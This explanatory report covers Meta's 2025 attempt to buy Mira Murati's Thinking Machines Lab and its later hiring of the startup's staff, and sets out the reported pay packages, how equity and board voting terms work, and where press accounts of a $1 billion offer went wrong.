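# Meta's failed bid to buy Thinking Machines Lab and its hiring of the startup's staff

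## The two companies before Meta's approach

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), launched it in February 2025. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, approached Murati about buying the startup. She refused, and Meta then tried to hire her employees one at a time. They also refused at first, but by April 2026 Meta had hired seven members of the founding team. Much of this account comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and Meta disputes parts of it.

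In the spring of 2025, Meta had money and data centers but had just released a disappointing family of AI models. Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, had no product or revenue, but it had a few dozen researchers whom any large AI lab would have liked to hire.

### Murati and her team

Murati, an Albanian-born engineer, worked at Tesla and at the augmented reality startup Leap Motion before joining OpenAI in June 2018. *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* (Reuters, 2025) reports that she led the development of ChatGPT. She often appeared beside the chief executive, Sam Altman, as the company's public face. She was interim chief executive for three days in November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman. She resigned in September 2024. Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left the same day and later became chief technology officer of her startup.

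Thinking Machines Lab announced its name and plans on February 18, 2025. In its mission statement, the company complains that a few top labs hold most of the knowledge of how advanced AI systems are trained, and that customers find those systems hard to adapt to their own needs. It promises to publish papers and code often, and to build systems that work with people instead of aiming only at full autonomy. Axios, in *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025), contrasted this with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, two other companies founded by former OpenAI executives, which it described as more single-mindedly devoted to AI more powerful than humans. But the Thinking Machines Lab mission statement also calls model intelligence the "cornerstone" and commits the company to building frontier models, so Murati needed the same kind of researcher as other frontier labs.

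Murati set the company up as a public benefit corporation, eWeek reported. This is a for-profit company whose founding documents commit it to a stated public good, which its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Such a company can still be sold, but its directors can cite the public good as a reason to turn down a high price. Murati's deciding vote on the board probably mattered more when Meta tried to buy the company.

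Reports differ on the team's size and make-up. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 named employees on launch day and identified at least seven as former OpenAI staff. Reuters put the team at about 30, with roughly two-thirds from OpenAI. A count later in 2025 put the founding team at 38, about half from OpenAI. Goldman's seven was a minimum, so it is consistent with the other two counts. The OpenAI group may have stayed about the same size as the startup hired from elsewhere, since two-thirds of 30 is about 20 people and half of 38 is 19.

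Some of the startup's staff had previously worked at Meta. Goldman lists it among their former employers, along with Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French company Mistral. The startup also credits its staff with work on PyTorch, Fairseq and Segment Anything, software projects that began in Meta's research lab.

Six people had the title of co-founder, according to Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, a profile by one of the startup's investors:

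- Mira Murati, chief executive
- John Schulman, chief scientist, who had also co-founded OpenAI and had then spent a few months at Anthropic
- Barret Zoph, chief technology officer
- Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice president
- Andrew Tulloch
- Luke Metz, a former OpenAI research scientist

The "founding team" is the larger group of early staff, whose members the press often calls "founding members", a term easily confused with "co-founders". Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, describe Zoph and Metz as co-founders and the researcher Sam Schoenholz as a member of the founding team. Seven departures from a founding team of 38 would be a serious loss, but a reader who confuses the two groups could think that nearly all of the six co-founders had left.

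### The seed round

A seed round is normally a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, when it may have little beyond a team and a plan. Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round*, cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that the largest seed deal of 2015 was $50 million and the largest of 2025, as of early April, was $200 million. The one recent precedent for a larger round was the $1 billion raised in 2024 by Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

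Murati's fundraising target rose quickly. In October 2024, before the company had a public name, the press reported that she was in talks to raise more than $100 million. By March 2025, Business Insider was reporting a $1 billion round at a $9 billion valuation. On April 10, about two months after the startup's launch, it reported that she now wanted $2 billion, at a valuation that two sources put at upwards of $10 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines reportedly raising $2B in funding* (2025) describes both Business Insider reports.

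A valuation is the price that investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. There are two ways to state it, and the coverage of this round mixed them up. The "pre-money" figure is what the investors think the company is worth before their cash arrives, and the "post-money" figure adds the cash. On June 23 Bloomberg reported, in *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), that the startup had raised close to $2 billion at $10 billion before the investment. On July 15 the company announced about $2 billion at $12 billion. SiliconANGLE, in *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025), took this to mean that the valuation had "shot up" since the earlier talks. More likely the price had not moved at all between June and July:

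$10 billion (before) + $2 billion (new cash) = $12 billion (after)

On those terms the new investors received 2/12 of the company, or about 17%.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* (Reuters) lists the other investors the startup disclosed: the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the technology companies Cisco and ServiceNow, the venture firm Accel and the trading firm Jane Street. Bloomberg's sources said Conviction Partners also took part. The government of Albania invested $10 million and had to amend the national budget to do so. The announcement confirmed news that had long been rumored, according to *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025). Kahn and Goldman describe the round as the largest seed financing in Silicon Valley's history.

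The startup had nothing to sell, according to the Reuters headline. Murati said that day that a first product would come within a couple of months and would include a significant open-source component. Subtracting the $2 billion in cash from the company's valuation leaves $10 billion, or more than $260 million for each of the 38 people on the founding team. This is a crude way to price a company, since it gives no value to plans, software or Murati's ability to recruit more people. Still, it suggests why a rival might try to hire the researchers, who are free to resign, instead of buying the company.

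The startup released the product, Tinker, as a limited trial in October 2025. It lets researchers and developers fine-tune open models, which means training a general-purpose model further on their own data until it does a particular job well. The startup runs the training on its own machines and handles scheduling, synchronization and recovery from faults, which Contrary Research identifies as the main saving for users.

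### Equity, vesting and what a departing employee gives up

Startups retain people mainly through equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Equity vests, which means the employee comes to own it gradually on a schedule, commonly over four years. Many schedules also have a one-year cliff, which means the first year's portion vests all at once on the first anniversary, and an employee who leaves before then keeps nothing.

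Suppose the startup promises a researcher 0.1% of the company, vesting monthly over four years with a one-year cliff. At a $12 billion valuation, the full stake is worth $12 million on paper, or $250,000 for each month of service.

| Researcher leaves after | Share of the promise kept | Value at a $12 billion valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 months | none | $0 |
| 12 months | one quarter | $3 million |
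| 18 months | three eighths | $4.5 million |
| 48 months | all of it | $12 million |

The example is invented, and actual contracts vary. On these terms, a researcher who joined at the launch in February 2025 would have owned no stock that summer, when Meta was making offers, but $3 million of it the following February. A cliff gives people a reason to stay only until their first anniversary.

The last column also slightly overstates the value of the startup's shares. Nobody can sell shares in a private company on a stock exchange, so the $3 million can't be turned into cash until the company goes public, finds a buyer or arranges a private sale. Meta's shares trade every weekday. Kahn and Goldman report that Meta and Google have offered AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which the recipients could sometimes turn into cash within months. But Meta was already one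 of the most valuable companies in the world, so its share price was unlikely to rise tenfold, while a startup's might. Kahn and Goldman note that equity in one of the new labs could eventually be worth billions to its founding team. Someone comparing the two offers had to decide how likely such growth was and how long they were willing to wait for it.

The last term, acqui-hire, describes a deal that a buyer makes mainly to obtain a company's employees. The buyer may purchase the entire company and then abandon its products, or it may leave the company in existence, hire its leaders and pay the investors in some other way, such as by taking a stake. Either way, the startup's investors usually get money. In ordinary poaching, a rival persuades employees to resign and pays them, while the startup's investors get nothing apart from whatever unvested equity returns to the company. Meta first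 tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab and ended up poaching its staff, a difference that mattered a good deal financially to Murati's backers.

### Meta and Llama 4

Meta had run an AI research lab since 2013, for years under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The lab had produced PyTorch, the programming toolkit that OpenAI and much of the industry adopted. From 2023 Meta also released the Llama series of language models. It published their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that outsiders could download the models and run them on their own machines.

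The fourth generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and was poorly received. Bloomberg News reported in June that Zuckerberg had expressed his displeasure inside the company and had staff working overtime. Meta also postponed a larger model, code-named Behemoth, amid doubts among its leaders about its capabilities. Zuckerberg evidently concluded that Meta had the wrong people or the wrong organization, because he then became closely involved in the AI effort and began changing both.

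Zuckerberg's first large move was to hire Alexandr Wang, the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, as part of Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the company. On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as Meta's chief AI officer. "Superintelligence" here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software-hosting company GitHub, took over AI products. Zuckerberg's memo to staff named eleven people Meta had already recruited for the effort.

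The new division absorbed the existing research lab and several other groups, and added a team called TBD Lab to build the next generation of language models. In August Meta reorganized the division into four parts: TBD Lab under Wang, the old research lab, Friedman's products group and an infrastructure team. The division had about 3,000 employees in 2025, nearly eighty times as many as the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab.

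Meta had enough staff but was short of people who had recently trained a leading model and could do it again. Wang's appointment did not by itself fill that gap, because Scale AI's business was preparing training data and testing language models for others. Murati had spent the winter assembling such a group, including several of OpenAI's senior researchers. Zuckerberg did much of Meta's recruiting himself that summer, writing to researchers directly and inviting some of them to his homes in Palo Alto and at Lake Tahoe. One recipient thought the message was a hoax and did not reply for several days.

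## Meta's approach to buy the startup and Murati's refusal

In the spring of 2025, Zuckerberg approached Murati about buying Thinking Machines Lab to get all of its researchers. She did not sell, and he later tried to hire them individually. Accounts differ, mostly over whether he made a real offer for the company and how much it was for.

### Was there an offer?

Alex Heath broke the story on June 20, 2025, in The Verge's *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence*, and Reuters relayed it in a one-line brief. Heath's sources told him that Zuckerberg had recently discussed buying Murati's startup and the other two companies. None of the talks led to a formal offer, he wrote, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy. He did not say which reason applied to which company.

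Six weeks later, on August 1, the Wall Street Journal published a firmer account. In *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had contacted Murati "a few months ago" and "offered to buy" the startup. When she said no, he approached more than a dozen of its about 50 employees in the following weeks. Jin and Hagey do not give the terms of the offer or Murati's reason for refusing.

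The Journal's article quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone calling its description of a pay offer to co-founder Andrew Tulloch "inaccurate and ridiculous". It also paraphrases him as saying that Meta is not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines.

All three statements can be true, although they appear to conflict. A formal offer to acquire a company is usually a written document with a price and conditions, which the company's board then considers. A chief executive who tells a founder over the phone that he would like to buy her company has made an offer in the everyday sense, but he is still far from making a formal one. If Murati turned Zuckerberg down at that point, Heath and the Journal were describing the same event. The Journal seems to use the word loosely elsewhere too. Jin and Hagey write that Ilya Sutskever "rebuffed an offer" for Safe Superintelligence, but Heath says those talks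 never became formal either.

The two accounts still differ a little, because talks that fail over price and strategy sound longer than an approach that the founder simply declines. Heath's later writing is closer to the account of a declined approach. In *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, a January 2026 issue of Sources, the newsletter he now writes, he recalled that Zuckerberg had approached Murati about a purchase but that the talks "didn't get far".

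Stone's statement is in the present tense, so it could be true in August even if Meta had tried to buy the startup in May and been refused. Several outlets turned it into a broader denial. Oneindia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1.5 Billion Offer Rejected by Mira Murati’s AI Cofounder* and Pavithran's *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*, in Gulf News, both report that Stone denied Meta had ever tried to acquire the startup, which the Journal's text does not support. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called Meta's public response to the whole episode a weak attempt at a "non-denial", which seems about right, since Stone apparently didn't deny the approach when he had the chance. But the Journal printed a paraphrase, and he may have said more.

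A third newsroom, The New York Times, reported in January 2026 that Meta "had discussed buying" the startup and that no transaction had resulted, according to the part of its article reproduced as Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. Most other coverage repeats the Journal or Heath, so it adds no evidence. Since three newsrooms reported some kind of approach, it very probably happened. It is much less certain that Meta offered a definite price. Most likely, Zuckerberg proposed a purchase informally and Murati refused before anyone had drafted terms.

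### When Zuckerberg approached Murati

If Meta's approach was part of Zuckerberg's response to Llama 4, it cannot have come much before April 2025. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), he began asking people for advice that month, shortly after the models came out. One of them was Alexandr Wang, who spoke to him for about 44 minutes and sent him a long memo two days later. Zuckerberg recalled its first principle as "you don't need a lot of people", because what matters is how good they are. The other main principle was a willingness to start from scratch.

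Thinking Machines Lab fitted the memo's advice well, though Witman does not connect the two. The startup was small, and Jin and Hagey report that many of its researchers came from the OpenAI division that built ChatGPT and taught models how to communicate with people. Even some of Murati's investors did not know exactly what she was building, so Zuckerberg would mainly have been buying the staff.

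The latest possible date is June 20, when Heath's story appeared. Between those limits, the sources give only vague timing. The vaguest is from 4o4 AI, a site that summarized an April 2026 TechCrunch article.

| Source | Published | When the talks took place | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Verge | June 20, 2025 | "recently" | May or June 2025 |
| Jin and Hagey | August 1, 2025 | "a few months ago" | April or May 2025 |
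| 4o4 AI, summarizing TechCrunch | April 2026 | "around this time last year" | roughly April 2025 |

May 2025 fits best, though April or early June would not be surprising. Zuckerberg may also have spoken to Murati more than once.

On any of these dates, Murati was raising her $2 billion seed round or had just finished. The press reported at the end of April that she was close to a deal, and Bloomberg reported on June 23, three days after Heath's story, that she had the money. So when Zuckerberg talked to her, she had, or was about to have, enough cash to run her company for some time without him. She also had a recent price from professional investors to compare with anything he suggested.

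### The $1 billion price

Many articles report that Meta offered $1 billion for the company. Heath and the Journal each had their own sources, but neither gives a price. The only billion-dollar offer in the Journal's article is the pay package for Tulloch.

The figure spread within days. By August 6 it was in the headline of Bizz Buzz's *Mira Murati Rejected $1 Billion from Meta* (2025), which relies on the Journal and an earlier Wired report. Oneindia wrongly attributes the price to the Journal. Pavithran mentions a "failed $1 billion acquisition attempt" without a source for the amount. StartupTalky's *Mira Murati Says No To $1 Billion Offer* repeats the figure and places Matt Deitke, a researcher who accepted $250 million from Meta, at Thinking Machines Lab. This contradicts the Journal's report that none of Tulloch's colleagues had left.

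The first outlet to print the price is hard to identify. The mistake probably began with the Journal's headline, which refers to a "$1 Billion Job Offer", while the article's opening paragraph is about the attempt to buy the company. A hurried writer could easily merge the two. Wired's report may have contributed to the mistake, since Bizz Buzz cites it for staff offers of $200 million to $1 billion. More careful retellings of the Journal's story, such as NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer* and an October 2025 Reuters report, do not give a purchase price.

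Larger outlets later repeated versions of the claim. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) referred to "reported billion-dollar offers to acquire her company and poach her talent", a phrase that does not separate the bid for the company from the offers to its staff. In April 2026 The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) mentioned the "reported $1 billion acquisition offer" again without saying who had reported it. BGR's *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers* instead describes the proposed purchase as a "multibillion deal" similar to Meta's investment in Scale AI, also without naming a source.

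The $1 billion figure has no source and makes little sense as a price. Investors were valuing the startup at $10 billion before adding their own money, so Zuckerberg would have been offering a tenth of that. Some discount might have been reasonable, because the $10 billion was a value on paper and Meta could pay in cash or publicly traded shares. But a 90% discount is hard to believe, given that Zuckerberg agreed that June to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI.

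If the round had already closed, the figure becomes absurd. The startup would have had close to $2 billion in the bank, and Meta would have been paying $1 billion for it. The investors would also have come first in line for the proceeds. Venture investors normally have a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back from a sale before other shareholders receive anything. On the usual terms, a $1 billion sale would have worked out like this:

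- investors are owed $2 billion and receive the whole $1 billion, losing half their money
- Murati, her co-founders and the staff receive nothing for their shares

Some investors did expect that the startup might sell for about this much, but only if it failed. Don Butler of the venture firm Thomvest explained in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) how a backer might justify the round. If things went badly, he reasoned, a company like Microsoft would probably pay "one or two billion" for Murati and her team, and the investors would recover their money. In the spring of 2025, nobody had reason to think that things had gone badly.

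The Next Web ends its article by suggesting that Meta was willing to spend more on hiring the startup's people individually than on buying the entire company, but this claim depends on a purchase price that nobody with first-hand sources has reported. If Zuckerberg was considering a price anywhere near the $10 billion valuation, hiring a handful of researchers probably cost less.

### Why Murati refused

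Nobody has reported Murati's reasons for refusing. The nearest thing to evidence is Heath's remark about price and strategy, which covers three companies. StartupTalky says she believed in her startup, wanted to stay independent and found $1 billion too little, but it cites no source and gets the price wrong.

Murati may have refused because she had launched the company only months earlier and investors were about to give her $2 billion for it. Selling to one of the world's largest technology companies would also have been awkward after her mission statement had criticized the concentration of knowledge in a few top labs, though Meta was then giving away its models' weights and could have argued that it shared her aims.

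Murati may not have been opposed to every deal. The Times account, as Infinity Compliance reproduces it, mentions her growing closeness to the chief executive of Anthropic alongside the talks with Meta. It also reports that three members of the founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, had urged her to strike a deal and had become deeply unhappy with the startup's direction and its trouble raising more money. The passage does not make clear whether they were already pressing her in the spring of 2025 or began months later, when the startup's prospects looked worse. She did not sell in either case, but if they were pressing her in the spring, she turned Zuckerberg down against the advice of some of her closest colleagues.

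### How Murati could refuse

Murati's financing terms prevented investors on the board from outvoting her on a sale. In an ordinary American merger, the board of directors must approve the deal before the shareholders vote on it. When founders have raised a lot of money, investors often hold enough board seats to outvote them.

The Information reported the terms in late April 2025, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, from documents that potential investors had seen. Murati's vote on the board would count for as much as the votes of all the other directors together, plus one. Suppose that every other director wants to accept an offer from Meta and she does not:

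| Other directors | Votes to sell | Murati's votes against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | No sale |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | No sale |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | No sale |

With one vote like everyone else, she would lose all three of these. An ordinary casting vote would not help her, because it only breaks ties and none of these is a tie. Investors in later rounds could ask for board seats, but under the formula each new director would add one vote to Murati's total as well as to the opposition's.

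Garfinkle asked several investors about this arrangement. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had been investing for 25 years, had seen it only once before, in another deal that same month. He thought it solved a problem, because investors tend to collect board seats with each funding round until they control the company. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures was more critical. He argued that a board exists to check major corporate decisions, and that if one founder wins every vote, the other members effectively lose their role in decisions such as when to sell the company. Zuckerberg tried to buy Thinking Machines within weeks of Okike's comments.

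According to Garfinkle, The Information also reported that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares. The team would keep a majority of the votes as long as it held more than 1/101 of the company's shares (just under 1%). If the company had 100 shares, for example, the team could own only 2 and still outvote the other shareholders by 200 votes to 98.

These shares protect the founding team from outside investors, but they don't necessarily protect Murati from the rest of the team. The founders' actual holdings are not public, but if Murati held 20 of the team's 50 shares and the other founders all wanted to sell, they would have 3,000 votes to her 2,000 and she would lose the shareholder vote. Only her vote on the board would stop the sale, by keeping it from reaching the shareholders. This example shows why the board vote was the more important protection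 for her personally.

Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where his special shares carry ten votes each. Garfinkle judged that Murati's control would be even tighter than Zuckerberg's. His would weaken if he sold enough of his shares, but Murati's board vote, at least as The Information described it, did not depend on how much stock she held.

The board provision may not have been in force when Zuckerberg called. It was part of the terms of the new investment, which the investors may not have signed yet if he approached Murati in May. This probably made no difference to the outcome, because until they signed, the new investors had no shares to vote and no board seats, and the decision would have rested with Murati and her co-founders.

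Murati also had a practical veto. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings told Garfinkle that clauses like these sometimes just formalize the control a founder already has. Thinking Machines Lab had no product that a buyer could run without its staff, many of whom had followed Murati from OpenAI. A buyer that overruled her would have risked paying billions of dollars for a company whose researchers could then resign.

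Murati's board vote let her decide any matter before the board, including a sale of the company. After she refused to sell, Zuckerberg approached her employees directly, and her vote gave her no say over whether they took jobs at Meta.

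## The pay packages Meta offered in summer 2025

In late July 2025, Wired published the first detailed account of Meta's offers to staff at Thinking Machines Lab. On August 1, The Wall Street Journal also described the package offered to co-founder Andrew Tulloch, Zuckerberg's main target. Neither outlet published an offer letter, and Meta disputes the sums.

### How Meta recruited

According to Wired, Zuckerberg began recruiting candidates with a WhatsApp message, then spoke with them in a long call. They next talked with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and other executives.

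Wired and the Journal both reported that Meta approached more than a dozen Thinking Machines Lab employees, or about one in four. Some of them may never have received a specific pay offer.

Tulloch got the most attention. Jin and Hagey report in the Journal that Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang both sent him repeated messages. He had worked for the company when it was called Facebook and had risen to distinguished engineer, one of its highest technical ranks. His pay had already been an obstacle for OpenAI in 2016, when its president, Greg Brockman, tried to hire him. Brockman told Elon Musk in an email that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and worried about taking a large pay cut. OpenAI was then offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Tulloch did not join OpenAI until seven years later.

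### The reported sums

Wired reported that one offer exceeded $1 billion over several years and that the others ranged from $200 million to $500 million over four years. Meta guaranteed some people between $50 million and $100 million in the first year. Jin and Hagey describe Tulloch's offer as a billion-dollar package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, with top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance".

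| Offer | Reported total | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest in Wired's range | $200 million | four years | $50 million |
| Largest in Wired's range | $500 million | four years | $125 million |
| Wired's single largest offer | over $1 billion | several years | over $167 million, if the period was six years |
| Tulloch's offer in the Journal, best case | $1.5 billion | at least six years | $250 million at most |

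The last two rows probably describe the same offer, because both newsrooms report one package of about a billion dollars and Meta's spokesman referred to a single large offer. Wired did not name the recipient, however, and BGR speculated that it might have been Murati.

Even the smallest of these packages was very large by Meta's standards. Meta's annual proxy statement, which tells shareholders what top executives earn, lists Bosworth's pay for 2025 (Meta, 2026). He received about $25 million, made up of a salary of about $1 million, a bonus of $2.3 million and a new stock award initially valued at $22 million. A researcher who accepted $200 million over four years would have earned about twice as much per year as Bosworth, the executive interviewing them.

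The first-year guarantees are harder to interpret, because Wired did not match them to particular offers. For someone with a four-year, $200 million package, a $50 million guarantee would just be an even share for the first year. A $100 million guarantee would pay out half the package in that year, leaving the recipient much less reason to stay for the other three. Meta did front-load some packages that summer. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times report that Matt Deitke's $250 million, four-year deal could pay up to $100 million in its first year.

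The Axios article also quotes the Journal's sentence about Tulloch, but replaces the words about top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance with an ellipsis. Without them, $1.5 billion looks like the amount Meta was offering, whereas the Journal had presented it as the most the package could be worth.

### Salary, bonus and stock

Nobody has reported how Meta divided the Thinking Machines offers between cash and stock. Bloomberg described the general design of Meta's packages in a July 2025 story about Ruoming Pang, an engineer Meta had hired from Apple for more than $200 million. According to the passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*, recruits to Meta Superintelligence Labs get a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares making up the largest part. The signing bonus may be higher for recruits who have to give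 up valuable startup equity. Murati's staff would have had a good case for a higher bonus, since most would not yet have passed a typical one-year vesting cliff.

Base salary is a small part of a package this large. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) lists top base salaries at Meta of $440,000 for research engineers and $480,000 for software engineers. Four years at $480,000 comes to $1.92 million, less than 1% of a $200 million package.

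For the stock, Meta normally uses restricted stock units, or RSUs. Each is a promise to deliver one share on a future date if the employee still works there. Meta's proxy statement explains how the company turned dollars into RSUs for its executives in March 2025:

1. The board's pay committee chose a dollar amount, which was $22 million for Bosworth.
2. It divided that amount by $701.32, the average closing price over seven trading days after an earnings announcement, and rounded up. This gave Bosworth 31,370 RSUs.
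3. One sixteenth of the RSUs vests each quarter for four years, as long as he stays.

After the second step, the dollar amount no longer affects what Meta owes Bosworth, which is 31,370 shares whether they trade at $300 or $1,500. A newspaper that reports a "$22 million award" is giving its value at the start, and the shares could be worth far more or less when he receives them. A new recruit's contract may differ in its details, but any award of a fixed number of shares works this way.

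Some recruits' packages apparently had further conditions. According to TipRanks, Bloomberg's sources said that much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service, so a recruit might not receive all of it. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* also says that most of Pang's pay depended on stock performance targets and on his staying. Lutz, however, writes that the stock grants often vest immediately. Bloomberg's version seems more reliable because it came from people with knowledge of the packages, while Fortune says it used generative AI for the first draft of Lutz's article.

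A company can make pay depend even more heavily on its share price by granting stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price". Exercising an option earns the holder the difference between the market price and the exercise price, so it is worth doing only when the market price is higher. NDTV's *No One From Team Accepted Meta's Big Offer* describes the Thinking Machines offers as a mix of salary and stock options, though journalists often use "options" loosely for any kind of stock pay.

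Meta gave its own executives a package of this kind in 2026, with a maximum value far above what it would have paid out at that April's share price. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*, calculate that Bosworth and two colleagues could each receive up to $921 million. Each has 79,324 RSUs and 653,865 options, with exercise prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. The $921 million assumes that the shares reach the highest of those prices. In late April 2026 they were trading at $671.34 (Fortune, 2026) and would have had to rise 66% to reach the lowest exercise price. At $671.34, the options would pay nothing and the RSUs would be worth about $53 million, or 6% of the maximum.

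Bosworth's award came months after the offers to Murati's staff, so it is not evidence that theirs had the same design. But a newspaper could fairly describe his package as "worth as much as $921 million", even though Meta could fairly object that it was worth a small fraction of that.

### An illustrative package

The following example is invented. Suppose that Meta offers a researcher $200 million over four years, made up of:

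- a salary of $500,000 a year, or $2 million in total
- a signing bonus of $23 million
- $175 million in RSUs, which at a share price of $700 means 250,000 shares, vesting evenly at 62,500 a year

The average is $50 million a year, the bottom of Wired's range. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the share price changes only once, soon after the researcher starts. The last column shows what the researcher would gain if granted 250,000 options with an exercise price of $700 instead of the RSUs.

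| Share price | Value of the RSUs | Whole package, with $25 million in cash | Average per year | Gain from options instead of RSUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by half, to $350 | $87.5 million | $112.5 million | $28.1 million | $0 |
| Holds at $700 | $175 million | $200 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Doubles, to $1,400 | $350 million | $375 million | $93.8 million | $175 million |

Three reporters could value the same offer at $112.5 million, $200 million or $375 million, depending on the share price they assumed. With RSUs, the researcher gets rich in every row, but with options, the stock part pays out only in the last row.

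A first-year guarantee would remove some of this risk. If the share price holds, the researcher gets $67.25 million in the first year: $500,000 in salary, the $23 million bonus and $43.75 million in shares. If the price falls by half, the researcher gets about $45.4 million. If Meta had guaranteed $50 million, it would have to make up the other $4.6 million, presumably in cash. The guarantees Wired reported would therefore have been worth the most to someone who doubted Meta's prospects.

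Meta's shares dropped more than 10% on a Thursday in October 2025, CFO Dive reported, after the company told investors that its expenses would grow much faster in 2026. A 10% fall from $700 would cut the value of the hypothetical researcher's RSUs by $17.5 million. Expenses were rising partly because of the pay of the AI staff Meta had hired that year. Susan Li, the finance chief, expected that pay to help make employee compensation the second-largest contributor to cost growth.

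By the same arithmetic, the Journal's description of Tulloch's package looks a little odd. If the basic $1 billion had been entirely RSUs vesting evenly over six years, the total would have reached $1.5 billion if the share price had risen steadily by between 13% and 14% a year. That would be a good run for a company of Meta's size, but hardly an extraordinary one. Perhaps the $1 billion already assumed some growth, or much of the package consisted of options or bonuses with demanding targets. The Journal's sources may also have been speaking loosely.

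When Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* noted that his terms were not public. The Next Web (2026) wrote that he had left Thinking Machines with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years, but that is the offer he had earlier turned down and may not be what he accepted.

In any case, Tulloch cannot have collected anything like $1.5 billion from a six-year schedule. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his departure in September 2026, about 11 months after he joined. If the package vested evenly over six years, he would have earned about 15% of it by then. His contract might have paid out faster, but companies usually set such long schedules to make leaving early expensive.

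### Meta's response

Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, answered both articles. He disputed the numbers each time without supplying any of his own.

| Wired's or the Journal's claim | Stone's response |
| --- | --- |
| Meta approached more than a dozen employees | Meta made offers to only "a handful"; he did not address the approaches |
| One offer exceeded $1 billion | One offer was sizable; he gave no figure |
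| Other offers were worth $200 million to $500 million, some with first-year guarantees | "The details are off" |
| Tulloch's package could have reached $1.5 billion | "Inaccurate and ridiculous"; any package is "predicated on a stock rising" |
| Nobody had accepted | No denial |

Stone confirmed that Meta had tried to hire Murati's staff and that one offer stood out from the rest. He disputed the number and size of the offers but did not deny that everyone had refused.

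The two counts may not conflict, since Meta could have approached 13 employees and made offers to five. But the number of offers affects what the recruiting drive might have cost. If the largest offer was $1 billion and the rest were within Wired's range, five offers would total $1.8 billion to $3 billion, and 13 would total $3.4 billion to $7 billion. Either total is below the startup's $10 billion pre-money valuation, and Meta would have paid it over several years, largely in stock.

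The Journal had already written that the $1.5 billion depended on extraordinary stock performance, which weakens Stone's objection about the share price. He may have meant that the Journal's sources had assumed an absurdly high price, or that they had the basic amount wrong too. "Inaccurate" could refer to either, or to a mistake about the number of years.

Stone's remark is harder to reconcile with Wired's report of first-year guarantees. If Meta promised someone at least $50 million in the first year, that money did not depend on the stock rising. Either Wired's sources were wrong about the guarantees, or Stone was describing only the larger, later part of the packages. His general statement that the details were off does not show which is true.

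Both sides had reasons to misrepresent the size of the offers. Stone asked Wired who was "spinning this narrative and why", a fair question because a researcher who has turned down a large offer, or a startup that has kept its staff, benefits from a bigger number. Meta had reason to play the offers down because it had thousands of AI employees on ordinary pay who could see the reports. Bosworth had already told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI's Sam Altman was dishonest to suggest that Meta was making $100 million offers to everyone it wanted.

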